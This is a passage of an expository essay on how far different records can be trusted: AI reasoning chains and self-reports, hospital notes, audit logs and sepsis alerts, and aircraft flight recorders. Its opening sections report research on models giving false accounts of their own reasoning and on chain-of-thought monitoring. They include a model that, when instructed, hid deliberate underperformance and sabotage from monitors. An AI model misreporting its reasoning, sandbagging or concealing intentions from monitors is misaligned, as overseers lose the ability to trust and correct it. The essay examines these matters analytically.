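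The researchers then asked each model why it had left the item out. The models disclosed the extreme reason in 1 to 18 per cent of runs. Qwen3-8B disclosed the mild reason in 14 per cent of runs, DeepSeek-R1 in 35 per cent and Qwen3-235B in 71 per cent. Otherwise the models usually gave respectable reasons unrelated to the inserted line, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. People did something similar when they justified choosing photographs they had actually rejected.

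These rates may understate disclosure of the mild reason. Hao and colleagues asked the question after every run with an inserted line, including those in which the item stayed on the list and the model had no omission to explain. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 44 per cent of the mild runs, so it could have disclosed the reason for as many as 63 per cent of the lists that left the item out. The same correction raises its rate for the extreme reason only from 5 to 7 per cent. The experiment is also an imperfect comparison of chains with later accounts, because the chain always contained the decisive line, which the researchers had written and inserted.

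A model can also give a wrong account without any interference. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the standard school method of adding the units and carrying the one. The answer was right and the method described was a valid way to get it, so nobody could have found the error in the explanation without looking inside the model.

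Training might improve retrospective reports. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI researchers had a model write a separate report after its answer, stating whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, so that admitting a violation would not lower the reward for the answer. Such a report could reveal a shortcut that the agent's reply concealed, but it is less likely to reveal an influence the model cannot detect, such as the way it adds numbers.

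Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training models so that their descriptions of themselves match their behaviour across many inputs. This suggests that asking the gentamicin agent whether it would have lowered the dose without the alert is more useful than asking why it lowered the dose. An investigator could check the answer by rerunning the agent without the alert. If the agent says no but lowers the dose in nearly every rerun, its account is wrong.

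Each kind of self-report can therefore help with a different part of the inquiry. The stored chain can reveal intermediate steps, and sometimes an intention that the agent never mentions to the user. The agent's reply shows what it told the doctor, but usually omits more than the chain does. A later explanation can answer questions that the chain did not cover, and training the agent to report on its own conduct can lead it to mention a rule it broke. Establishing that an alert controlled the order still requires rerunning the agent, because none of these reports can show it.

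### Monitorability in 2026

AI companies also use monitors, usually other models, to read chains while their models are working and catch misbehaviour. A model's *monitorability* is how well a monitor can detect its misbehaviour from the evidence available. An incomplete chain can still be useful for this. If an agent writes that it plans to disable a safety check, a monitor can stop it without knowing everything that led to the plan.

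OpenAI relies on this kind of monitoring. Several of its researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called it valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* (2026) notes. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over the content of its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could hide deliberate underperformance and some kinds of sabotage.

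Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so it shows what Astra can do more than what it normally does. OpenAI found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. It saw no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text, and suggested that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the argument that chains of thought are most informative when a model needs them, but it is OpenAI's assessment of its own model.

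Future models could write down less of their reasoning. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which can pass information through the same layers several times before producing text. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable. OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a core research goal, but it concluded that auditors also need methods that do not depend on the chain of thought.

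## Medical studies that compare one record with another

Hospitals often hold two records of the same event. For example, a nurse writes down a patient's pulse while a monitor stores it, or a doctor writes a note about a consultation during which the computer system logged every click. Researchers can count how often the two records disagree. A disagreement does not show which record is wrong, so some studies add a third source, such as an observer in the room.

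### Handwritten and automatic vital signs

Several studies of anaesthesia compared the values staff wrote down with those monitors stored, and reported that the handwritten values were less extreme. Researchers call this *smoothing* and suspect that staff favour numbers that look normal. If they do, a handwritten chart could hide a dangerous fall in a patient's oxygen.

Tomlinson, Pimentel and colleagues (2018), in *Smoothing Effect in Vital Sign Recordings*, suggested two more innocent explanations. Monitors produce false readings, and a clinician who leaves one out is correcting the record. Monitors also take readings far more often than people do, so they record brief extremes that a handwritten chart misses even if every entry is accurate.

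To allow for both, the researchers compared readings from the same moments. They used records from an Oxford ward where patients were recovering from major abdominal surgery. For each vital sign, they had between 3,740 and 3,896 pairs of readings from up to 271 patients. They compared each handwritten value with the monitor's median over the surrounding five minutes, so that a momentary false reading would have little effect. Because blood pressure readings appeared both on the paper chart and in the monitor's log, they could match the clocks by using the monitor's time for the whole set of observations.

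If staff were smoothing the handwritten readings, the gap between the two records should have widened as the readings became more abnormal. Tomlinson and colleagues found no significant widening for heart rate or breathing rate, and a significant but small one for blood oxygen. At an oxygen level of 91 per cent, which is low, the handwritten figure was about 0.9 percentage points too high, which is less than the error of most oxygen sensors.

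Individual entries were much less reliable than the averages. For heart rate, 95 per cent of the differences should fall between 17 beats a minute below the handwritten value and 15 above it. Gaps of this size would often change a patient's early warning score, which staff use to spot deterioration. A chart that is accurate on average can therefore still mislead an investigator about a particular moment.

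An earlier hospital study found a gap of 6.5 percentage points between handwritten and monitor readings when oxygen was below 90 per cent. Tomlinson and colleagues objected that the study had selected these cases by the monitor's reading. Some of the monitor's low readings will be too low by chance, so the handwritten values beside them will look too high even when they are right. This is a strong objection, but the Oxford results come from a recovery ward, so they do not rule out smoothing by an anaesthetist who deals with an emergency and fills in the chart afterwards.

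Automatic records also omit information. *Artifacts annotations in anesthesia blood pressure data by man and machine* describes a hospital system that receives 12 blood pressure readings a minute and stores only their median. A 20-second fall in pressure could therefore be missing from the record, even if staff in the operating theatre saw it on the screen.

A record may also omit which device produced a number. *Association of an Automated Blood Pressure Measurement Quality Improvement Program* covers 11 American clinics that replaced manual cuffs with automatic monitors. Staff still favoured certain final digits in the readings, but less than before. Some may have kept using the manual cuffs, but the researchers could not check because the medical record did not show how staff took each reading.

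### Doctors' notes and what observers saw

A doctor's note is harder to check than a pulse reading because no machine records an examination. For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (2019), Berdahl, Moran and colleagues therefore sent observers into two American emergency departments. The observers followed nine trainee emergency physicians through 180 consultations, made audio recordings, and ticked off each step of the physical examination on a form. The doctors had agreed to be observed but thought the researchers were studying how they worked and how long it took.

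Emergency notes usually include a *review of systems*, a list of questions about symptoms in up to 14 parts of the body. The typical note documented all 14, but the recording typically supported five. The recordings confirmed 755 of 1,961 documented systems, or 38.5 per cent. Many doctors had used a single statement that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have covered all 14. When they ignored that statement, the share confirmed rose to 54.2 per cent. Observers confirmed 760 of 1,429 checkable entries for the physical examination, or 53.2 per cent.

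The researchers suggest explanations for the unsupported entries other than a wish to deceive. American payment rules have tied doctors' fees to what they document since 1995, and record software can fill in standard text automatically. The unsupported entries were also concentrated in examinations less relevant to the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, observers failed to confirm 3 of 55 documented examinations of that area, but 27 of 33 of the ears, nose and throat. An investigator therefore has more reason to trust "abdomen soft" than "ears normal" in such a patient's notes.

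An unconfirmed entry may still be accurate, because a supervising doctor also signed each note and may have examined the patient when the trainee's observer was elsewhere. On the other hand, three of the original 12 trainees withdrew, citing privacy, when they learned the study's real purpose, and their notes may have been less accurate than the rest. The counting rules also favoured the doctors, because the researchers counted as many systems as possible from the recordings and as few as possible from the notes.

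Notes can also omit what another record contains. *Quality of Drug Allergy Documentation in a Resource-Limited Paper-Based Hospital in Pakistan* compared the allergy entries in patients' drug charts with those in their clinical notes. The two agreed for only 28.4 per cent of patients. In almost every disagreement, the drug chart had an entry and the notes had none. A doctor who read only the notes would have missed most of the recorded information, so a blank in the notes was poor evidence that nobody had asked about allergies.

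Human scribes helped write nearly all the notes at one of the two hospitals Berdahl and colleagues studied. The confirmed share was similar with and without scribes (36.7 and 40.1 per cent for the review of systems, and 53.6 and 52.8 per cent for the examination), though the study was too small to detect a modest difference.

When an AI scribe drafts the note from a recording of the consultation, the contemporaneous record is itself an automated output. As with a referee's signature in Nevada, a doctor's signature on the draft would not prove that she had checked it. The hospital could test the software by Berdahl and colleagues' method if it kept the recording, the draft and the signed note. Comparing the draft with the recording would show what the software had invented or left out, and comparing it with the signed note would show what the doctor had changed. Without the recording, the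 hospital could not tell whether a draft was unedited because it contained no mistakes or because the doctor had not looked for any.

### What audit logs capture

Audit logs avoid some of these problems because nobody has to write them. Federal rules require American hospitals to record activity in their electronic health records. Nearly all such systems now log at least who opened which patient's record, when, and what they did there. The logs' purpose was to control access to private information, but researchers also use them to study how doctors and nurses work.

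Rule, Chiang and Hribar, in *Using electronic health record audit logs to study clinical activity*, reviewed 85 such studies published up to July 2019. Only 19 checked their results against another source, and only nine of those used direct observation. The other ten used methods such as asking staff what they had done or asking the software's supplier what a log entry meant.

One study that checked its interpretation of log entries against what observers saw had assigned 5.9 per cent of the entries to the wrong activity. Estimates of how long a doctor used the record during a visit ranged from 33 per cent too low to 43 per cent too high, and estimates of the length of a whole appointment from 14 per cent too low to 29 per cent too high. Even allowing for errors of this size, Cigna's reported 1.2 seconds per claim would be too short for a careful review, but the errors could matter if a case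 depended on whether a doctor had spent two minutes or three on a file.

Logs record when somebody did something, so researchers have to decide whether the person was working or away during a gap between entries. In the studies that Rule and colleagues reviewed, some researchers treated a gap of five minutes as the end of an activity, while others used gaps of four or six hours to identify the end of a shift. In most of the 85 studies, the researchers did not explain how they had prepared their logs for analysis.

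Software suppliers now calculate some of the measures that researchers use to study how clinicians use electronic health records. Rule, Melnick and Apathy (2022), in *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, found that 40 of the 102 studies they reviewed used such measures. *Accuracy of Physician Electronic Health Record Usage Analytics using Clinical Test Cases* describes a test of a supplier's measures at a mental health hospital in Toronto. A research assistant worked through ten scripted tasks in a copy of the hospital's system, timed each one from a screen recording, and compared the times with the supplier's figures. The differences ranged from 9 to 60 per cent.

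Some discrepancies came from definitions. The supplier counted a patient as seen only if the doctor completed a certain action, such as filling in a form. It counted work between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. as "after hours", whatever shift the doctor was on. The system could also count writing time toward a different part of the record. An investigator who received only the supplier's summary would not know any of this. The test involved one person over three days, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere. However, any hospital could repeat it with few resources before relying on such figures.

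Even an accurate log covers only what people do in the software. It omits telephone calls, conversations and paper notes, a limitation listed in 19 of the studies in the 2019 review. According to six of the reviewed studies, researchers would need interviews or similar methods to learn why someone acted.

### Timestamps against testimony

Logs are more useful for testing a specific claim about who opened what, and when. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Electronic records and metadata* describes a malpractice case in which a patient suffered a bowel injury during a hysterectomy and claimed that the operation had been unnecessary. The surgeon testified that he had reviewed all her test results and scans beforehand, and several expert witnesses supported his decision to operate.

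The audit log contradicted the surgeon. He had not opened the scans and other studies until after the patient sued, and had not looked at relevant laboratory results before the operation. He had also altered the record to justify the surgery, and the log recorded when he did so. The case settled. The surgeon paid $90,000 towards the other side's costs because the experts had based their evidence on false information. He also faced the possible loss of his licence.

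Without the log, the court would have had a plausible written record, the surgeon's testimony and supportive experts, all of which depended on the surgeon's own account. However, the magazine does not name the parties, and the case settled, so no judge or jury ruled on the evidence.

An audit log identifies an account rather than a person. If a junior doctor logs in and a surgeon looks at a scan over the junior doctor's shoulder, the log will show only the junior doctor. Contemporary OB/GYN warns that a court may then presume that the surgeon never looked, unless he can prove he did. The surgeon in the hysterectomy case might have explained the unopened scans this way, but that would not have explained why he altered the record.

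An opened screen does not prove that someone read it, though some logs are detailed enough to help show whether they did. One surgery department could tell which trainees had opened only the written report of a scan, which had opened the images, how many images each had viewed and for how long. A trainee who viewed 200 images over ten minutes probably examined the scan, but even this log could not show whether she noticed the abnormality.

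Timestamps also mislead people about when things happened. In *What if It's the EP's Word Against an EMR Timestamp?* (2017), Michael Bresler, a professor of emergency medicine who has served as an expert witness, points out that a timestamp shows when someone made the computer entry, not when the event happened. A doctor may order an urgent drug aloud at 12:01 and enter the order at 12:15, after the patient is stable. The record then suggests a 14-minute delay that never occurred.

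When clocks disagree, records can show events in an impossible order. In an example from the same article, staff record a patient's heart tracing at 23:57, and at 00:30 the doctor writes that it shows a heart attack. Another timestamp shows the tracing was completed at 00:45, so the doctor seems to have described the test 15 minutes before it was finished. The same could happen in a resuscitation if a nurse noted the time of the first shock from a wall clock while the defibrillator used its own clock.

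Bresler says that some software can insert a newly reported allergy into a patient's earlier records. A doctor who gave the drug before anyone knew about the allergy would then appear to have ignored a warning.

Late notes are common, because doctors and nurses often write up their work at the end of a shift or from home. Dean Sittig, a specialist in health records, suggests that lawyers examine everything the doctor did in the system during the period, not only the entries on the patient who sued. A doctor who wrote notes on eight patients in a row at the end of her shift was probably catching up, but it is more suspicious if she returned to one patient's note after hearing of a death.

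The contents of a late note can also make it less credible. One case in the article concerned a nursing home patient on blood-thinning drugs who fell and hit his head. A nurse recorded that she had checked him exactly on the hour and at 15, 30 and 45 minutes past, but she made the entries hours later, after he had died. Ken Zafren, an emergency physician who reviewed the case for the patient's side, accepted that a busy nurse may write notes late, but he doubted that a nurse too busy to write anything down had made every check at a precise quarter-hour.

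### Sepsis alerts that follow the doctor

The order of events also affects how accurate an automated alert appears to be. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a health-record company, makes the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses a patient's electronic record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 throughout a hospital stay. The first version's inputs included antibiotics, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection.

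Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They took each stay's highest score up to a cut-off, then moved the cut-off earlier. The AUC in the table measures how well these scores separated patients with sepsis from the rest; guessing would give 0.5. The other columns use the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6.

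| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Kamran and colleagues counted four orders as signs that clinicians had recognised sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture, and a test for lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood of very ill patients. In about 85 per cent of sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria. When the researchers removed all scores produced after the first such order, the model did no better than guessing. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model seemed to be responding to tests and treatments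 that clinicians had already ordered.

The model had less information earlier in a stay, which may explain part of the fall. The four orders are also an imperfect sign of recognition. A doctor may order a lactate test for some other reason, and the model would then lose credit for a warning about something she did not yet know.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* also raised doubts about the first version's timing. At two county emergency departments in 2023, the alert's median warning time was 0 minutes, so about half the alerts came no earlier than the sepsis itself. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of this version have produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

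Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the criteria, and was only slightly lower, from 0.80 to 0.90, for predictions made before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis. It outperformed the first version at every site.

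Staff at these hospitals were receiving the new version's alerts, which makes the result harder to interpret. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert that prompted a doctor to do both could therefore have helped create the case it appeared to predict.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by running the second version without showing its scores to clinicians. The software stored scores for 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. Under a similar definition of sepsis, the AUC was 0.89. It did not fall when the researchers used only scores from before the first blood culture or the first intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they used only those from before the first lactate test.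 The second version is therefore much better than Kamran and colleagues' result for the first would suggest, but how much better depends on which order is taken to mark the moment clinicians recognized sepsis.

False alarms remain common. When Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. A log showing that a doctor dismissed a sepsis alert is weak evidence of carelessness if at least 74 per cent of such alerts are wrong. The rate of false alarms also influenced mock jurors in the radiology experiment. An accurate early score does not prove that the alert changed anyone's treatment. Showing that would require comparing care with and without the alert.

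### What a one-click reason is worth

The lists from which doctors choose an override reason vary widely. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* found 177 different reasons in use at ten sites. One site offered three options and another 100, and some had nothing to do with drug interactions. Three groups of reasons accounted for 78 per cent of overrides: the doctor would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk. Two hospitals' override reasons may therefore differ partly because their doctors chose from different lists.

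Researchers can test the reason staff select for overriding an alert by reading the rest of the patient's chart. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) did this in the intensive care units of an American teaching hospital. Over five months, staff overrode 26,501 alerts and gave "Inaccurate warning" as the reason for 268 of them. The study examined the 93 that concerned doses, allergies or drug interactions. A pharmacist and a research assistant independently judged whether each override was appropriate, and a physician settled any disagreement.

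| Alert type | Overrides reviewed | Judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Allergy | 48 | 40 (83%) |
| Drug interaction | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 93 | 61 (66%) |

The reason was most informative for allergy alerts. In 30 of the 48 cases, the patient had already taken the drug without trouble. In others, the software had matched the wrong ingredient, such as by treating a recorded allergy to heparin as an allergy to the salt water that carried it. Staff corrected only one of the allergy entries during the patient's stay in intensive care. They recorded that the alert was wrong but didn't change the data that had caused it, so it could fire again for the next doctor.

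The result for drug interactions reflects less badly on the doctors than it appears to. The reviewers judged an override inappropriate if the combination could harm the patient, however rarely, and by that standard almost no interaction alert could be inaccurate. The doctors may have meant that the risk was small for a patient under constant monitoring, but the software did not let them add a comment to explain this once they had selected a reason.

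Only 22 of the 493 clinicians who overrode alerts ever chose "Inaccurate warning", and even the one who chose it most often gave other reasons for most overrides. These 22 probably chose it deliberately. The results are therefore weak evidence about more popular options such as "Will monitor", which a doctor in a hurry might select every time.

Chart review is also a limited test, because it compares the click with a chart that may be wrong. If the chart describes an examination that never took place, as some of the emergency physicians' notes may have done, a reviewer could approve an override that nobody had good grounds for. Reviewers also cannot see reasons that the doctor never wrote down, and this study did not interview the doctors.

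A reason that describes a future action is easier to check. If the gentamicin doctor clicked "will review chart", the audit log should show whether anyone using her account opened the patient's chart afterwards. If she clicked "will monitor", the laboratory system would show whether she ordered another kidney test before the one that revealed the damage. If she ordered none, that would prove only that she did not follow up in that way. She may have meant to order one and forgotten, or asked a colleague to do it.

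## Aircraft accident investigations

US rules require commercial airliners to carry two recorders that can survive a crash. The *flight data recorder* stores measurements from the aircraft's systems and controls. The *cockpit voice recorder* stores the sound in the cockpit, including speech, radio calls and warnings. It therefore captures conversations, which a hospital's audit log mostly leaves out. Investigators can often use both recorders to work out, almost to the second, what commands an automated system sent and how the pilots moved the controls. They usually know less about what the pilots saw, because the recorders do not store everything on the screens.

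### Commands, movements and displays

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) presents the official Indonesian investigation of the crash of Lion Air flight 610. The flight data recorder held 1,790 kinds of measurement and covered about 69 hours, spanning the aircraft's last 19 flights.

Some of these measurements record a command, such as a signal for a motor to move part of the tail. Others record a movement, such as the position of that part afterwards. The two can differ because a command has no effect if a pilot has cut the motor's power, and a pilot can move the part by hand without a command.

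KNKT concluded that the captain's screen had shown warning flags for airspeed and altitude on four of the flights before the crash. It inferred this from a saw-tooth pattern in the data, which meant that the values were invalid and that the flags would have appeared. Even an exact copy of the screen would not show whether the captain looked at it.

### Lion Air 610

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had equipped this model with MCAS, a program that pushes the nose down when a sensor indicates that it is too high. It does this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail. On this flight, the left sensor gave a false reading that differed from the right sensor's by about 21 degrees, and MCAS kept responding to it.

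The pilots could bring the nose back up with electric switches on their control columns. The recorder stored their commands separately from the automatic ones, along with the stabiliser's position. KNKT could compare the three to work out what had moved the stabiliser on this flight and on the previous one.

| Automatic command | Pilots' electric command | Stabiliser | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
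| Nose down | None | Moves nose down | The software moved it |
| None | Nose up | Moves nose up | A pilot moved it with the switch |
| Nose down | None | Does not move | A pilot had cut the motor's power |
| None | None | Moves | A pilot turned the trim wheel by hand |

After the pilots retracted the flaps for the last time, the recorder stored at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up commands from the pilots. At first the pilots' commands largely offset the automatic ones. In the final minute the pilots' commands became shorter than the software's, the stabiliser moved steadily further nose down, and the aircraft dived. If the recorder had stored only the stabiliser's position, investigators would have seen it move back and forth about 60 times without knowing which movements the software had commanded.

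The voice recorder gives some idea of what the pilots were paying attention to. The captain asked for the unreliable airspeed checklist, and the first officer took just over a minute to find the right page. The microphones twice picked up what sounded like the trim wheel, which turns when the stabiliser moves. The sound was therefore audible in the cockpit, but that does not prove either pilot noticed it.

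The previous evening, another crew had flown the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same false reading. Their captain noticed the stabiliser moving by itself and cut the power to its motor. When he restored the power a few minutes later, the automatic movement returned almost immediately, so he cut the power again and used the hand wheel for the rest of the flight. He had unintentionally run a causal test, which showed that the stabiliser moved by itself only when its motor had power.

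The data recorder also showed a mistake in this crew's memory. They recalled that a take-off configuration warning came about two seconds after they raised the landing gear, but that warning works only while the main wheels are on the ground.

### What the previous captain wrote down

After landing in Jakarta, the captain wrote in the maintenance log that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed and that a warning light for differential pressure had come on. He left out the *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control column to warn that the aircraft is about to stall, although it had been active for about 96 minutes. He also left out that he had cut the power to the stabiliser motor.

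His separate safety report to the airline came closer to identifying the problem, stating that the "STS", or Speed Trim System, was "running to the wrong direction". He had noticed the movement but attributed it to the wrong automatic function. He again mentioned neither the stick shaker nor the power switches. The airline's safety department acknowledged the report at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after the crash.

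Both records were contemporaneous but incomplete. According to KNKT, the captain did not mention the stick shaker because he believed the faults he had reported were causing it. His diagnosis therefore determined what he recorded. A mechanic who knew about the stick shaker and the power switches might have reached a different diagnosis. KNKT listed the missing information among the factors contributing to the accident, because neither the engineers nor the next crew had it.

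The captain decided to fly on to Jakarta, and none of the three checklists he used included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport. Because the crash makes his decision easy to condemn, it is fairer to compare him with other pilots who did not know how their flights would end. Boeing had records of 30 flights with stick-shaker warnings between 2001 and 2018. The crew turned back or diverted on 24 of them and continued on five, including this one. The decision on the remaining flight is unknown. Most crews were therefore more cautious than this captain, though their situations differed. For example, one of the five flights that continued was already on its final approach when the warning began.

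The flight recorder data did not show why Boeing had let MCAS move the stabiliser so far, so investigators needed records about the system. When Boeing first assessed the danger of MCAS activating by mistake, MCAS could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds but kept the same hazard rating. Its simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser movement but not the stick shaker or the disagreeing instruments that a false sensor reading would also cause. The Lion Air pilots had to deal with all three at once.

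### Air France 447

The Lion Air investigators could distinguish the software's commands from the pilots' because both went to the same motor. Automated advice that a pilot reads from a screen is harder to trace. Investigators faced this problem after Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board.

The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, explains that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 UTC. The co-pilot in the right seat took control and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, stalled and fell into the sea about four minutes later.

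Each pilot's main screen had a *flight director*, a pair of bars that show which way to steer to reach a chosen target. If the bars had indicated that the co-pilot should pull up, the automation would partly explain the climb. However, the data recorder did not store the bars' positions, so BEA had to calculate them.

The calculation required the airspeed measured on the co-pilot's side, which the recorder had not stored either. BEA reconstructed it from other recorded data, maintenance messages the aircraft had sent by radio, and data stored in its guidance computers. The co-pilot's probe had frozen by 2:10:05 and was clear for good by 2:10:46, but it had cleared at least once in between. BEA calculated the longest and shortest times it could have been frozen but could not determine which was more likely.

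The bars also disappeared and reappeared as the computers rejected and accepted the airspeed data. The table lists the main periods before the long stall warning.

| Time | Flight director bars | How well BEA could place the pitch bar |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2:10:08 | Holding cruise altitude | Relatively well |
| 2:10:08 to 2:10:17 | Absent | |
| 2:10:17 to 2:10:21 | Returning to cruise altitude | Maximum position only |
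| 2:10:26 to 2:10:36 | Climbing at 6,000 feet a minute | Maximum position only |
| From 2:10:47 | Climbing at 1,400 feet a minute | Relatively well |

AINonline's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) goes further in its headline than this evidence allows. The co-pilot had already raised the nose enough to set off a brief stall warning at 2:10:10, two seconds after the flight director bars vanished. The bars cannot explain why he kept pulling back while they were absent. When they reappeared with a climb target, the pitch bar at first pointed down, and he lowered the nose somewhat.

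The headline is more plausible for the seconds before the long stall warning at 2:10:51, when the bars indicated a slightly higher nose and the co-pilot raised it. But for several minutes before the autopilot disconnected, he had also been suggesting a climb above the clouds. He might have pulled up because of the bars, because of his earlier plan, or because he was startled. The match alone doesn't show which, just as a doctor's agreement with an alert doesn't show why the doctor made that decision.

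The BEA simulated the flight without the co-pilot's control inputs and found that pitch and altitude would have changed only slightly, so his inputs caused most of the climb, rather than the turbulence. It could not run a similar test to find out what the co-pilot would have done without the flight director.

The flight data recorder stored every movement of the pilot's sidestick. His sideways movements were clearly attempts to level the wings, but the BEA could not determine what pitch or altitude he was aiming for. The voice recorder did not help, because he never told his colleague what he was trying to do with the aircraft's nose.

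Neither co-pilot mentioned the long stall warning. The voice recorder captured it, but the BEA could not rule out that they had failed to identify it, because another alarm had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds. Earlier incidents made this failure seem less specific to this crew, since almost all the other crews who had heard a stall warning after losing their airspeed readings had considered it surprising and irrelevant.

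BEA's *Interim Report n°3* (2011) recommended that regulators require recorders to store the position of the flight director bars and the flight information displayed on the right side as well as the left. It also recommended a camera that filmed the whole instrument panel, with strict rules on who could view the images. These recordings would have replaced much of the calculation, but they would not have shown whether the co-pilot was following the bars.

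### How often pilots follow collision warnings

Two crashes cannot show how often pilots normally follow automated advice. Collision warnings are better evidence because they are much more common and require a specific movement. Most airliners carry TCAS, a system that issues instructions to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

In *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, Kuchar and Drumm (2007) of MIT Lincoln Laboratory used radar data to compare how aircraft moved after collision warnings near Boston with the response the system's designers had assumed. The designers had assumed that the pilot would react within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute. Only 13 per cent of responses met this standard. In another 63 per cent, the pilot moved in the right direction, but more slowly or gently. In the remaining 24 per cent, the pilot moved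 in the opposite direction.

The compliance rate is therefore 13 per cent if it excludes slow or gentle responses and 76 per cent if it includes them. As with agreement rates in hospitals, neither figure shows how often the warning determined what the pilot did, since an air traffic controller may already have told some of the pilots to climb. Some who went against the warning may have seen the other aircraft and judged that they could avoid it. Radar data cannot show the pilots' reasons, but an airline could look for evidence in its own flight data and ask the pilots soon afterwards.

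### Air India 171

A flight recorder can store the position of a switch without identifying who or what moved it. On 12 June 2025, an Air India Boeing 787 crashed seconds after leaving Ahmedabad, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau stated in its preliminary report a month later that the two engine fuel switches had moved from "run" to "cutoff" about a second apart. About ten seconds later the first switch moved back to "run", and the second followed, but too late for the engines to recover.

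According to the same report, the voice recorder picked up one pilot asking the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replying that he had not. The report did not identify the speakers, conclude that either pilot had moved the switches, or give a motive.

The two recorders therefore support a sequence of events, but they are not enough to accuse either pilot. The recorded exchange is evidence of what one pilot believed when he asked the question and what the other was willing to say in reply. Both could have been sincere if one of them had moved the switches without realising it, or if something other than a pilot's hand had changed the recorded state. Deciding between these possibilities requires other evidence, such as an examination of the switches and their wiring.

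### Cameras in the cockpit

A cockpit camera might have shown whether someone moved the Air India switches by hand, and who it was. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, has been asking for such cameras since 2000. It cannot require them, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, can.

The NTSB's *Install Crash Resistant Recorders* argues that video would have been "extremely helpful" in explaining what crews did in several recent crashes, including those of the 737 MAX in Indonesia and Ethiopia. In 2015 the board replaced its original recommendations with new ones covering existing and newly built airliners. By August 2024 the FAA had not required cameras in any airliner's cockpit.

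The case for cameras is stronger for smaller aircraft, many of which carry no recorder. The NTSB reviewed its investigations from 2005 to 2020 of crashes that killed the crew of turbine-powered aircraft such as charter planes and helicopters, and in 83 per cent of them the aircraft had no recording equipment. A camera would be the main record of the flight in such aircraft, whereas in an airliner it would fill gaps in the voice and data recordings.

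Canada's Transportation Safety Board joined the campaign after a fire brought down Swissair flight 111 off Nova Scotia in 1998. TSB (2003) recommended that regulators around the world agree on a requirement for cameras. The Canadian regulator supported the idea at first, but later refused to act until other countries did.

Pilots' unions object that cameras would invade their members' privacy in a workplace where they spend most of their day, and that employers, prosecutors or the media could misuse the images. According to the TSB, the Air Line Pilots Association also plays down what cameras would add to an investigation. The TSB is a party to this dispute, so its summary of the union's position may understate the union's case. The FAA has raised concerns about privacy, data security and cost, and has said it lacks compelling evidence that cameras are needed.

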